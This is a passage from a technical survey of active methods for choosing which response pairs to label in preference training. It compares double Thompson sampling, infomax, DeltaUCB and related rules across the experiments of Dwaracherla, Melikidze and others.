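In the experiment, Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, generated 100 candidate responses for each prompt from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. After every batch of 32 labels, the reward model trained on the 3,200 most recent labels. Double Thompson sampling and infomax used the ten-headed ensemble.

The labels came from a simulated rater, a reward model built on Gemini Pro, which is far larger than Gemini Nano. It was trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and agreed with the recorded human choice on about 75% of held-out comparisons. To label a pair, it scored both responses and drew the winner at random, using the Bradley-Terry probability from those scores. Two labels on the same pair would agree only about 62% of the time on average, roughly as often as if raters split three to one. Dwaracherla and colleagues intended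 this noise to represent a pool of raters with different tastes.

The best-of-100 test used 2,048 prompts outside the training data. For each prompt, the simulated rater gave the probability that it would prefer the response the reward model picked over a single ordinary response from Gemini Nano. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and the reported curves average it over five random seeds.

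They also tuned the competing methods, trying temperatures from 0 to 1,000 for Boltzmann sampling and finding that low ones worked best. Always taking the highest-scoring candidate first and sampling only the second did not help. Widening the ordinary reward model's hidden layers from 128 units to up to 2,048 did not substantially help either, so the ensemble's extra parameters are unlikely to explain its advantage. Adding heads improved double Thompson sampling up to about ten heads and made little difference after that.

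### How large the saving was

Double Thompson sampling had the highest win rate of the four methods. With roughly 3,000 labels, collected in about 94 batches, it matched the performance that passive sampling reached with 30,000. Dwaracherla and colleagues interpret their curves as showing that the proportional reduction in labels grows as more labels are collected, though they call the plots inconclusive. They suggest that the reduction might reach several orders of magnitude with billions of interactions.

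A tenfold reduction in labels can come from a small difference in quality. All the win-rate curves flattened as labels accumulated. Once passive sampling's curve is nearly flat, even a small gain takes thousands of labels, so a slightly better method can reach the same win rate with far fewer. The ratio between the numbers of labels needed would keep growing as the curve flattened, even if the gap in win rate stayed the same, so extrapolating that ratio to billions of labels is speculative.

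Part of double Thompson sampling's advantage over passive sampling may come from labeling better responses rather than from using uncertainty. The final test depends on ranking the few best responses out of 100. Passive sampling mostly collects labels on ordinary responses, whereas double Thompson sampling collects them on responses that at least one head ranks first, which are closer to those few. Low-temperature Boltzmann sampling also concentrates on high-scoring responses, but it doesn't use uncertainty and does much worse than double Thompson sampling. That comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of uncertainty than the one with passive sampling.

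Even that comparison varies both the selection method and the number of reward networks, since Boltzmann sampling used one network and double Thompson sampling used ten. Averaging ten networks could make a reward model more accurate regardless of how its labels were chosen. But the two kinds of model did about equally well on single labels in the earlier test of joint predictions, which suggests that averaging contributed little.

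Infomax did very well in the early batches but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Both used the same kind of ensemble, so the gap comes mainly from how they chose pairs. Dwaracherla and colleagues suspect that infomax fell behind because, as mentioned earlier, it keeps refining its estimates of poor responses. For example, a label on the pair D and E might still improve the heads' estimates of good responses to other prompts early in training. Once the heads reliably score both D and E as poor, a better estimate of which is worse does little to improve results on a test that uses only the top-scoring response.

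### Recovering from an error

Dwaracherla and colleagues also tracked the reward models' predictions for one prompt and two responses. The simulated rater preferred the first response 57.5% of the time. After 40,000 labels, the reward model trained with double Thompson sampling correctly predicted a preference for the first response, while the one trained with Boltzmann sampling predicted a preference for the second.

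The ensemble's average prediction had also favoured the wrong response at some points, but the upper end of its confidence interval, two standard deviations above the average, always stayed above 50%. The ensemble therefore still treated the first response as possibly better, and later labels corrected the average. The Boltzmann model had no such interval and did not recover from its error.

The prompt came from the evaluation set, so neither algorithm could request a label on it. The correction must have come from labels on other prompts that changed how the heads scored these two responses. The case illustrates how a label on one prompt can help with another, but it is a single prompt chosen for that purpose, so it doesn't show how often such recoveries happen.

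### What the experiment left out

Because the policy never changed, better labels could improve only the choice among Gemini Nano's existing responses. Dwaracherla and colleagues chose this design to save computation and to avoid the extra settings that reinforcement learning needs. They therefore did not test whether the saving in labels would hold in the full loop, where the candidates change as the policy improves. They also trained only the reward heads, and the frozen backbone limited what the heads could learn from any number of labels.

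The simulated rater gave the method an advantage by drawing its labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which the reward heads also assumed. Human raters may not follow that model. The experiment also left out multi-turn conversations, in which a response can be valuable because of what it leads the user to say next.

Using fewer labels also required generating more responses. Around 3,000 labels with 100 candidates each take 300,000 responses, compared with 60,000 for 30,000 passively sampled pairs. Generating five times as many responses is worthwhile when people write the labels, but less clearly so when the rater is an AI judge that costs little more to run than the policy.

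Later results depended on how the labels were used. Melikidze and colleagues got poor results from a version of double Thompson sampling when they trained a policy on the labels with DPO. Asghari and colleagues' 2026 system, which updates the policy as labels arrive, instead chooses pairs for the information they provide.

### One sampled model writes both responses

An earlier proposal used a single draw for each pair. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models*, treated the language model itself as the reward function, with the logarithm of a response's probability as its reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the predicted chance that response y₁ beats y₂ is then

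π(y₁ | x) / (π(y₁ | x) + π(y₂ | x)).

Training on comparison labels adjusts these probabilities directly. The aim was a policy that matches how people's preferences are distributed. If two-thirds of people prefer one answer and a third prefer another, the policy should give the answers in those proportions rather than always giving the majority's.

The algorithm explored by keeping an ensemble of complete language models. For each prompt, it picked one member at random to generate both responses. Every member then trained on the label, with its own random reweighting of the data and regularization towards its own initial weights.

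An experiment tested this method in a toy language with two tokens, where prompts and responses were each 64 tokens long. A small recurrent network defined the ideal distribution of responses and supplied the labels. The learners received 64 labels per round for 100 rounds, and the results are averages over 20 seeds. The ensemble approached the ideal distribution much faster than a single model trained the same way. Convergence sped up as the ensemble grew from 10 members to 50, but with diminishing gains.

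Xu, Dong and colleagues did not compare this method with one that draws a different member for each response. In principle, drawing one member for both responses loses the direct test of a disagreement between two members. If head 1 in the five-response example were a policy of this kind, its two responses would most often be A and B, on which all the heads agree. But such comparisons are more useful when the aim is to match a whole distribution rather than find a single winner, because the learner needs accurate relative probabilities for ordinary responses as well as the best ones.

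The single-draw method's ensemble members generate the responses themselves, while double Thompson sampling can choose only from what the current policy has generated. If a member gives a rare response too high a probability, it will generate that response often, so raters will see it and their labels can correct the error. The single-draw method also needs only two responses per prompt instead of 100. But it stores and trains ten complete language models rather than ten small heads, which takes about ten times as much memory and compute as one model.

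## Choosing the most informative comparison

Double Thompson sampling sends raters two responses that might each be the best. Infomax instead sends the pair whose label should reveal the most about which heads are right, regardless of how good the responses are.

### The infomax rule

For each prompt, the rule works as follows.

1. Sample N candidates from the policy and score each one under M heads.
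2. For every pair of candidates and every head m, compute the predicted chance that the first response beats the second: Pₘ = σ(rₘ(x, y₁) − rₘ(x, y₂)).
3. Compute the variance of that chance across the heads: V = Σₘ (Pₘ − P̄)² / (M − 1), where P̄ is the mean.
4. Send the pair with the largest variance to the rater.

Dwaracherla and colleagues applied the rule to 100 candidates, which form 4,950 pairs, and estimated each variance from 30 random draws of a head. The system that Asghari and colleagues built uses 16 candidates, which form only 120 pairs. Checking every pair takes little compute, because the language model processes each candidate only once and the rest is arithmetic on the scores.

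In the five-response example, the variance is about 0.24 for D and E, infomax's choice, and about 0.10 for A and C.

### Variance as a stand-in for information gain

The variance approximates the information gain, which is how much a label is expected to reduce uncertainty about which head is right. With equally credible heads, it is

I = h(P̄) − (1/M) Σₘ h(Pₘ), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

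The function h is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome, which is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the outcome is certain. The first term measures how unpredictable the label is for the ensemble as a whole. The second term measures how unpredictable the label would remain if we knew which head was right, so it represents noise among raters.

| Pair | Chance that the first wins, heads 1 to 5 | Entropy of the label | Part due to noise | Information gain | Variance |
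|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 62% under every head | 0.956 | 0.956 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 88%, 27%, 88%, 27%, 73% | 0.967 | 0.715 | 0.252 | 0.098 |
| C and E | 50%, 99.9%, 50%, 99.9%, 88% | 0.768 | 0.510 | 0.258 | 0.066 |
| D and E | 2%, 98%, 2%, 98%, 27% | 0.994 | 0.272 | 0.722 | 0.243 |

The label for A and B is almost as unpredictable as the label for D and E, but all of its entropy is noise. In the extreme case, every head predicts exactly 50% for a pair, so the label has a full bit of entropy but provides no information gain.

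When the heads' predictions are close together, the information gain is approximately proportional to V / (P̄(1 − P̄)). Variance and information gain therefore give nearly the same ranking among pairs whose average prediction is near 50%, but variance undervalues pairs whose average prediction clearly favours one response. For example, the predictions for C against E have a third less variance than those for A against C, yet a label for C against E is slightly more informative, because heads 1 and 3 give C an even chance of winning while heads 2 and 4 give it a near-certain win.

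High variance does not always reflect disagreement about what raters want. Asghari and colleagues illustrate the rule with a reading-comprehension question about a 1933 American order against hoarding gold. The lowest-variance pair consisted of two almost identical sentences, while the highest-variance pair gave the same answer with different supporting explanations. The researchers chose these examples using the initial heads, which had not yet been trained on any labels, so the variance shows only that the backbone represents the two responses differently.

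### When the information is irrelevant

In this table, comparing D and E helps decide between A and C, even though every head ranks D and E below A. Heads 2 and 4 are the only ones that score C above A and the only ones that score D above E. If the heads are reweighted using Bayes' rule, a win for D raises the chance that C is best from 40% to 87%, and a win for E lowers it to 1%. Comparing A and C directly would change it less, to 74% if C wins or 18% if A wins.

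Now suppose that D's scores under the five heads were 0, 0, −4, −4 and −2, and E's were −4, −4, 0, 0 and −2. The variance for this pair would be 0.23, still the largest of the ten, so infomax would choose it again. But the heads that score D above E would no longer be more likely to score C highest, so the chance that C is best would stay at 40% whichever response won. Infomax treats the two cases alike because it uses only the variance for the pair being compared.

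Which case is more realistic depends on why the heads disagree. If they disagree about something general, such as whether raters like long answers, comparing two poor responses can settle the question for good responses too. If they disagree about which of two particular factual errors is worse, the label probably won't help much with other comparisons. Labels on many different prompts would tend to settle the general questions first, which fits the 2024 result that infomax did well early and later fell behind double Thompson sampling.

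The objection is weaker when the candidates are already good, and they get better when training improves the policy between batches. It is also weaker when the reward model has to be accurate on poor responses, because if the reward model overrates a poor response, reinforcement learning can train the policy to produce it often.

One remedy is to add relevance as a separate criterion. *DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) selects comparisons for simulated robots using both epistemic uncertainty and relevance to the current policy, then uses clustering to remove pairs that are too similar. It reports better results than earlier methods with the same number of queries on several walking and manipulation tasks.

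### Choosing the prompt as well

Infomax takes the prompt as given, but some prompts have no informative pair among their candidates. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, choose the prompt and both responses together. Their theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the numbers in a fixed embedding, with unknown weights θ. If z is the difference between the two responses' features, the uncertainty of a pair is

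b = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = λI + Σₛ σ′(zₛᵀθ̂) zₛ zₛᵀ.

The sum runs over the pairs already labeled, θ̂ is the current estimate of the weights, and λI is a small starting value for H. The factor σ′ is the slope of the logistic function, equal to p(1 − p) when the predicted chance of winning is p. The rule selects the prompt and pair with the largest b.

Suppose there are two features, λ is 1, and the responses in each of the first 100 labeled pairs differed by 1 in only the first feature and were about equally likely to be preferred. Each label adds about ¼ to the first diagonal entry of H, raising it from 1 to about 26, while the second stays at 1. A new pair that differs by 1 in only the first feature then has b = 0.20, and one that differs by 1 in only the second has b = 1. The rule therefore favors pairs unlike those already labeled.

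This measure is closely related to infomax. For small uncertainties, the variance of the predicted preference is about p²(1 − p)² b², and the information gain is proportional to p(1 − p) b². Das and colleagues' rule ranks candidates by b alone, so it doesn't rank a pair lower when the winner is already almost certain. In *Active Reward Modeling*, Shen, Sun and Ton argue that labeling should balance covering the space of representations with comparing responses that differ moderately in reward. The combined rule in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* follows similar logic.

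Das and colleagues also prove that choosing prompts at random can fail. In their construction, each prompt has two responses, and the first is always better by the same amount. On all but one of N prompts, the responses differ only in the first feature. On the exceptional prompt, the better response has less of the first feature but more of the second. If T is much smaller than N, a random sample of T prompts probably misses the exceptional one. The fitted model then assigns the whole difference in reward to the first feature and picks the worse response on that prompt.

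With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, this happens at least 98% of the time. Das and colleagues' rule would select the exceptional prompt by the second label, because only that prompt involves the second feature. They prove that under their rule the shortfall in reward on the worst prompt shrinks as 1/√T, where T is the number of labels, so halving the shortfall takes four times as many labels.

The theorem measures quality on the worst prompt, and the failure is less alarming when quality is averaged over all prompts. In the example, the shortfall is 9.2 on one prompt and zero on the other 9,999, an average of less than 0.001. Worst-case quality matters for rare but dangerous requests, though most experiments with language models report averages.

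Das and colleagues tested a batch version of the algorithm. With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and film reviews from IMDb, it produced a better reward model and a better policy than random selection did. They found a similar improvement in the policy with Gemma 2B, a two-billion-parameter Google model, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

### Optimism about the best response

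Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, use upper confidence bounds, which judge each option by the best value that the data still allow. For each response, they estimate the chance that it beats a randomly chosen opponent, with an upper bound U and a lower bound L. Their algorithm selects the prompt that maximizes

max over y of U(x, y) − max over y of L(x, y).

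The method then compares the response with the highest upper bound against a random opponent. Suppose one response to a prompt might beat a random opponent between 40% and 90% of the time, and another between 5% and 35%. The prompt's score is the highest upper bound minus the highest lower bound, or 90 − 40 = 50 percentage points. Uncertainty about the weaker response does not affect the score because neither of its bounds is the highest. This keeps the method from favoring poor responses, as infomax can, at least when choosing the prompt and the first response.

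The random opponent simplifies the problem because each label directly measures one response's chance of winning. Das and colleagues object that it may waste labels, so they choose both responses actively. They also consider Mehta and colleagues' assumptions about the reward restrictive. For a language model, a truly random text would lose to almost anything, so Mehta and colleagues draw the opponent from the reference model. They estimate uncertainty with dropout, switching off random parts of the network on repeated runs and measuring how much the output probabilities vary.

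In a synthetic test with ten random reward functions and 500 comparisons each, the full method had lower regret than both random selection and a version that chose responses optimistically but prompts at random. Choosing prompts therefore lowered regret. In the experiments with language models, the only baseline was DPO on randomly selected prompts and responses, so those results do not separate the effect of choosing prompts from that of choosing responses.

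Mehta and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 3 8B on various combinations of four datasets, with labels from GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o then judged each policy's responses against the model's responses before preference training. The active method usually did better, especially later in training, and they report improvements of over 13% at a fixed label budget. They call the results somewhat noisy, with high standard errors, because they could do only a few repeated runs. An improvement at a fixed budget does not show how many labels random selection would need to match it.

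One of the datasets tests whether a model learns to leave a quiz question blank when it would otherwise give a wrong answer. The active method left more of these questions blank than the other method, but blanks were rare with both. Responses sampled from the policy seldom included a blank, so few comparisons could teach the preference for one.

### Weighing information against quality

Information-directed sampling, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy proposed in 2014, makes the trade-off between learning and quality explicit. In its simplest form, it picks the option with the lowest ratio

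(expected regret)² / (expected information about which option is best).

In the original five-response table, showing A and C has an expected regret of 0.70, measured in reward, and their label gives 0.24 bits of information about which response is best. The ratio of squared regret to information is therefore about 2.1. Showing D and E gives 0.66 bits but has an expected regret of 4.3, so the ratio is 28, and the rule chooses A and C. With the altered scores for D and E, their label would give no information about which response is best, so the rule would never choose them.

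Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025) brought this approach to preference learning in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*. Asghari and colleagues group it with methods that use an exploration bonus to steer the policy towards responses whose reward is uncertain. They put the data-efficiency gains from earlier work on active exploration at two to five times, but give no separate figure for this method. Their own system, information-directed exploration, has a similar name but selects pairs by variance alone, without weighing regret.

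### Deciding whether to ask at all

An algorithm can instead keep the pair it has and decide whether to ask a rater to compare the two responses. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, begin with a theoretical algorithm that requests a label only when an uncertainty measure like b exceeds a threshold. They prove that it requests at most on the order of d²/Δ² labels, however many rounds it runs, where d is the number of features and Δ is the smallest gap in reward between a best response and any worse one. The algorithm has to know Δ to set its threshold. Halving Δ quadruples the bound, and with text Δ may be tiny because a best response usually has near-duplicates that are only slightly worse.

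Their practical method is simpler. It trains a policy with DPO on a fixed set of response pairs and uses the policy's implicit reward:

- if |r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)| < Γ, ask for the label;
- otherwise, train on a pseudo-label, which names the response that the model itself scores higher as the winner.

With Γ = 1.5, the method asks whenever the model gives the favourite less than an 82% chance. (The 2024 paper prints the inequality the other way round, but its explanation and its label counts fit only this version.)

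This threshold does not measure epistemic uncertainty. If a model had learned the mean scores in the five-response example, the threshold would select A and B for labeling, although every head makes the same prediction for them. It would skip C and E, whose mean scores differ by 3.2, although a label for that pair is as informative as one for A and C. A pseudo-label on such a pair also reinforces the model's existing prediction, whether or not it is correct.

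Ji and colleagues tested the method on Zephyr, a language model with seven billion parameters, using about 62,000 pairs that already had labels. They averaged the model's scores on six public benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Training | Labels used | Average | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
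| Before preference training | 0 | 57.29 | 40.36 | 27.90 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 | 41.41 | 30.17 |
| DPO, all pairs | 62,000 | 58.66 | 41.88 | 29.72 |
| Threshold 1.5 with pseudo-labels | 32,000 | 59.01 | 45.52 | 28.51 |
| Threshold 1.0 with pseudo-labels | 16,000 | 58.12 | 48.41 | 20.39 |
| Threshold 1.2, skipped pairs left out | 43,000 | 58.50 | 41.79 | 28.81 |

Ji and colleagues conclude that their method matches or beats DPO with about half the labels. But ordinary DPO had made nearly all of its improvement by 35,700 labels, so stopping it early would have saved almost as many. When they left the skipped pairs out of training instead of giving them pseudo-labels, their method scored slightly below the early-stopped DPO run while using more labels. Its advantage therefore came from training on the model's own predictions, not from choosing better pairs to label.

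That advantage also depended on one benchmark. Without TruthfulQA, the method would average 61.7 on the other five, compared with 62.0 for full DPO. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 60.1 before preference training to 58.9. With the lowest threshold, where about three-quarters of the pairs received pseudo-labels, the GSM8K score dropped well below its starting point. None of these benchmarks measures whether people prefer the model's responses, which was the purpose of training on the labels.

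Two later methods, *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2026) and *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF* (Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), also select data for training a policy directly. The second borrows the Sharpe ratio from finance, where it divides an investment's average excess return by its variability. Asghari and colleagues tried several approaches without a reward model and found that the best of them improved on offline collection but fell well short of online training with a reward model.

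## Choosing pairs with a clear quality gap

Double Thompson sampling and infomax both select pairs based on what the reward model would learn from their labels. DPO trains the policy directly on the labeled pairs, so each pair must also be a good training example. A pair that helps identify the best response can be a poor training example for the policy.

### Why two strong responses teach DPO little

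Differentiating the DPO loss gives the change that one label makes to the policy:

β σ(−m) [∇ log π(y_win | x) − ∇ log π(y_lose | x)].

Here m is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which the policy's weights must move to make response y more likely. At the start of training m is zero, so σ(−m) is ½. If raters prefer y₁ with probability p, the average update is then

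β (p − ½) [∇ log π(y₁ | x) − ∇ log π(y₂ | x)].

With the mean scores from the five-response example, A beats B 62% of the time and beats D 98% of the time. The factor p − ½ is 0.12 for A and B but 0.48 for A and D, so a label on A and D pushes the policy about four times as hard on average. Labels on A and B also push it in the wrong direction 38% of the time. If the two responses are nearly the same, their gradients mostly cancel, so the update is small whichever one wins.

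### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that the difference in quality within a pair can matter more than the quality of either response. Their hypothesis is that there are natural preference pairs with two properties:

- the preferred response is no better than what the model can already write, so training the model to imitate it would not help;
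- preference training on the pair nevertheless improves the model beyond the level of the preferred response.

They first tested this with an easily counted feature, the number of bold section headings. A small Llama model wrote 5.9 headings per response on average. After training to imitate responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO training to prefer three headings over two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference brought the number down to 1.1, and training on pairs where both responses had three headings left it almost unchanged. The model had learned whether to write more or fewer headings, but nothing in the data indicated how many to write.

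A more practical test used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model that had not yet had preference training. Geng and colleagues trained it on pairs in which the preferred response always came from a 3-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, without using a judge to rate them. Tülu's average score over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, even though the 3-billion model averages only 57.5. Training on Tülu's original preference data, which had responses from much larger models and ratings by GPT-4o, gave an average of 63.0.

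Their theoretical explanation concerns a simpler problem, in which two teachers answer yes-or-no questions and a student learns to favor the better teacher's answers over the worse one's. The two pushes cancel when the teachers agree, so the student learns only from questions on which they disagree, where exactly one teacher is right. Suppose the teachers are right 60% and 50% of the time. However their errors overlap, the questions on which only the better teacher is right outnumber those on which only the worse one is right by 10% of all questions. On average, training therefore pushes the student towards the correct answers, even if it is already right 90% of the time. The student can still pick up the teachers' errors, but Geng and colleagues prove that it usually improves if the problem has enough dimensions for those errors to be nearly unrelated to the student's own, and if training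 stops in time.

The hypothesis is only that such pairs exist, so some gaps may not help. When Geng and colleagues paired seven sizes of Qwen model in all 21 combinations, the benefit grew with the average gap up to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then leveled off. Training Tülu on pairs from the 72-billion-parameter model and the 32- or 14-billion one made it worse than before. During that training, both responses became less likely under the policy. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the policy's own, because training then discourages good behavior.

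### Two rules that look for a gap

Melikidze and colleagues turned the idea into two selection rules that use a reward model's uncertainty. Double reversed Thompson sampling changes only the second half of double Thompson sampling:

1. Draw plausible rewards for all the candidates and take the response with the highest.
2. Draw again and take the response with the lowest.
3. If both draws pick the same response, redraw the second as in double Thompson sampling.

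In the five-response example, suppose each draw is one of the five heads. The highest-scoring response is again A with probability 3/5, and the lowest is D with probability 3/5 and E with probability 2/5. The rule therefore selects A and D most often, with probability 9/25. The published version draws each response's reward separately and uniformly from its interval, and it also selects A and D most often, about 38% of the time.

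The other rule, DeltaUCB, involves no random draw. It picks the ordered pair with the largest optimistic gap,

(r̄(y₁) + βu(y₁)) − (r̄(y₂) − βu(y₂)),

where β is again the scaling factor for the intervals. This amounts to taking the response with the highest upper bound and the one with the lowest lower bound, unless they are the same response. With bounds one standard deviation wide on each side, C has the highest upper bound, 2.92, and D the lowest lower bound, −4, so the rule selects C and D. It prefers C to A because C might be better, although C's mean is lower.

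Neither label would reveal much about the reward. Under the infomax information-gain formula, comparing A and D gives about 0.05 bits of information on which head is right, and comparing C and D gives 0.005, while comparing D and E gives 0.72. Both rules use uncertainty to search for the extremes of the candidate set rather than for a comparison whose outcome is uncertain.

### The ActiveUltraFeedback experiment

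Melikidze and colleagues used about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. For each prompt, they collected one response from each of 30 open-weight models, which came from 12 families and had 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. A selection rule picked two of the 30 responses. An AI judge, Qwen 3 with 235 billion parameters, had scored every response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the response in the pair with the higher average became the preferred one. After every 64 labels, the 20-head ensemble that guided the selection trained on the data collected so far.

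They then used each finished dataset to train two models, both starting from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. They trained a policy with DPO and tested it on GSM8K, TruthfulQA, IFEval (a test of following precise instructions) and AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares the model's answers with a reference model's. They also trained an ordinary reward model and tested it on RewardBench 2, which measures how well a reward model recognizes better answers. Before this training, the average scores on a scale from 0 to 1 were 0.506 for the policy and 0.290 for the reward model.

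| Selection rule | Responses judged per prompt | Average score of winner and loser | Policy gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 4.52, 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Infomax | 2 | 3.67, 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 4.86, 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 2 | 4.75, 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 4.71, 2.11 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
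| MaxMin (judge's best against judge's worst) | 30 | 4.93, 1.61 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen (large Qwen against small Qwen) | 0 | 4.55, 2.92 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Double Thompson sampling found excellent responses, as intended, but paired them with others almost as good. The resulting policy improved half as much as one trained on random pairs. Infomax mostly chose small models whose quality was hard to predict, and it produced the smallest gain in the table.

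Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models as noise. On the reward-model test, Infomax's lead of 0.019 over random pairs is therefore within noise, but double Thompson sampling's deficit of 0.054 is not. AlpacaEval 2 contributes heavily to the policy averages because its scores moved much more than those on the other tests. The new rules still lead without it, with mean gains of 0.083 for double reversed Thompson sampling and 0.067 for DeltaUCB, compared with 0.036 for random pairs and 0.019 for double Thompson sampling.

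The headline figures for the new rules are probably somewhat too high. Over five random seeds, the average policy gain was 0.114 for double reversed Thompson sampling and 0.101 for DeltaUCB. Their reward-model gains fell to 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the single result for random pairs. Part of the drop may come from tuning. Melikidze and colleagues tried 12 combinations of ensemble settings for each rule that used uncertainty, then chose the best for DPO and the best for reward modeling based on the resulting test performance. Random selection had no ensemble settings to tune. The advantage in policy training is far too large for tuning to explain, but the advantage in reward modeling may not be real.

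Results on three other prompt collections, the largest with 272,000 prompts, are consistent with this interpretation. On every collection, the new rules produced at least twice the policy gain of random pairs, while double Thompson sampling and infomax produced smaller gains than random pairs. The ranking of methods by reward-model score varied across collections. On the largest, random pairs scored 0.360, between double reversed Thompson sampling at 0.348 and DeltaUCB at 0.383.

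MaxMin's result raises a doubt about the role of uncertainty. MaxMin has the judge score all 30 responses and pairs the highest with the lowest, yet its policy gain matches the five-seed average for double reversed Thompson sampling. A wide gap in quality therefore seems to be enough for the DPO result, and the ensemble helps by finding that gap without 30 judgments. A plain reward model might do this equally well by pairing the responses it scored highest and lowest. Melikidze and colleagues did not include that comparison, which would have shown what the uncertainty estimates added.

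### One-sixth of the data

The abstract's claim of comparable or better results from one-sixth of the annotated data comes from training on parts of each dataset. Policies trained by DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the new rules outperformed those trained on 60,000 pairs chosen at random, by the older dueling-bandit rules, or by UltraFeedback's procedure. UltraFeedback's procedure has a judge score four random responses, then pairs the best with one of the others.

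The five-sixths saving in labels is specific to policy training. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the complete dataset without active selection, a saving of one third. Random pairs also worked well for reward models, and Melikidze and colleagues suggest that variety matters more for reward modeling than a large quality gap. A reward model has to rank many kinds of responses, including some that are close in quality, and a dataset that pairs excellent answers with terrible ones contains few close comparisons.

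### When no labels are needed

DeltaQwen produced the best DPO policy on the UltraFeedback prompts without any comparison labels. It always treats the response from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model as better than the one from the 0.6-billion-parameter model. Geng and colleagues had found that model size was a good substitute for a judge, since preferring the larger model agreed with GPT-4o's ratings 80.5% of the time in their data. For DPO on common benchmarks, a label-saving method therefore has to compete with a rule that needs no labels, and double reversed Thompson sampling only roughly equaled it.

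Pairs chosen by this heuristic make poor training data for a reward model, with a gain of 0.100 compared with 0.278 for random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety of responses from two related models. A reward model could also fit the labels by learning to recognize the larger model's style, which would be little help in judging answers from other sources. The heuristic also needs a model family whose larger members are reliably better at the task, which may not be the case in a specialized field or a language that the family handles badly.

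### A different ranking under IPO and SimPO

DPO keeps widening the gap between winner and loser, but more and more slowly. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) instead aims for a fixed gap in the policy's log probabilities, measured relative to the reference model. SimPO drops the reference model and sets a minimum lead for the winner in log probability, averaged per token so that long responses are not at a disadvantage. Melikidze and colleagues trained policies with both IPO and SimPO on the same datasets.

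| Selection rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 0.046 | 0.123 | 0.166 |
| Infomax | 0.016 | −0.264 | 0.013 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.128 | 0.103 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 0.127 | 0.158 | 0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.175 |
| DeltaQwen | 0.137 | 0.098 | 0.145 |

Double reversed Thompson sampling stays at or near the top throughout, but most of its lead over random pairs disappears. Under SimPO the difference is 0.015, equal to the standard deviation across training seeds. DeltaQwen falls below random selection under both methods. Double Thompson sampling, which looked harmful under DPO, matches random pairs and DeltaUCB under IPO. IPO training with Infomax badly damaged the policy, whose GSM8K score dropped from 0.758 to almost zero.

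Chen, He and colleagues (2026) offer a possible theoretical reason in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*. With unlimited labels, IPO's solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(bW), where W is the response's average chance of beating the opponents in the data, and b is larger when the penalty on drift is weaker. If every opponent is as poor as D, A wins 98.2% of the time and B 97.1%, so IPO barely separates them. Against opponents as good as C, A wins 65% and B 52%, so IPO separates them much more. Under the Bradley-Terry model, by contrast, the solutions of some other objectives don't depend on which pairs the data contain. Strong opponents may therefore be more useful for IPO than for DPO. However, the formula assumes that both responses come independently from one distribution, and a rule that pairs the best with the worst violates that assumption.

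The ranking may also have changed partly because the training settings differed. The DPO runs went through the data three times, while the IPO and SimPO runs went through it once, at a quarter of the learning rate. Melikidze and colleagues had tuned these settings on UltraFeedback's original pairs, not separately for each selection rule.

### Why the 2024 experiment favored double Thompson sampling

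Dwaracherla and colleagues had found that double Thompson sampling performed best of four rules, and much better than choosing pairs at random. The two experiments differ in nearly every part of their design.

| | Dwaracherla and colleagues (2024) | Melikidze and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100 from one small model | One from each of 30 models |
| Random draw | One head scores every candidate | A separate draw for each response |
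| Backbone of the ensemble | General language model | Model already tuned to predict rewards |
| Labels | Random, following Bradley-Terry probabilities | Fixed by the judge's scores |
| What learns from the labels | The ensemble that chose the pairs | A new policy or reward model |
| Test | Best of 100 responses, picked by the reward model | Benchmarks for the policy and the reward model |

Neither group varied these features one at a time, so any explanation of their opposite conclusions is interpretation. The choice of test may explain them. The best-of-100 test favors labels that compare strong responses, whereas DPO learns from the contrast within each pair. The same pairs did as well as random ones when IPO replaced DPO, which supports this explanation.

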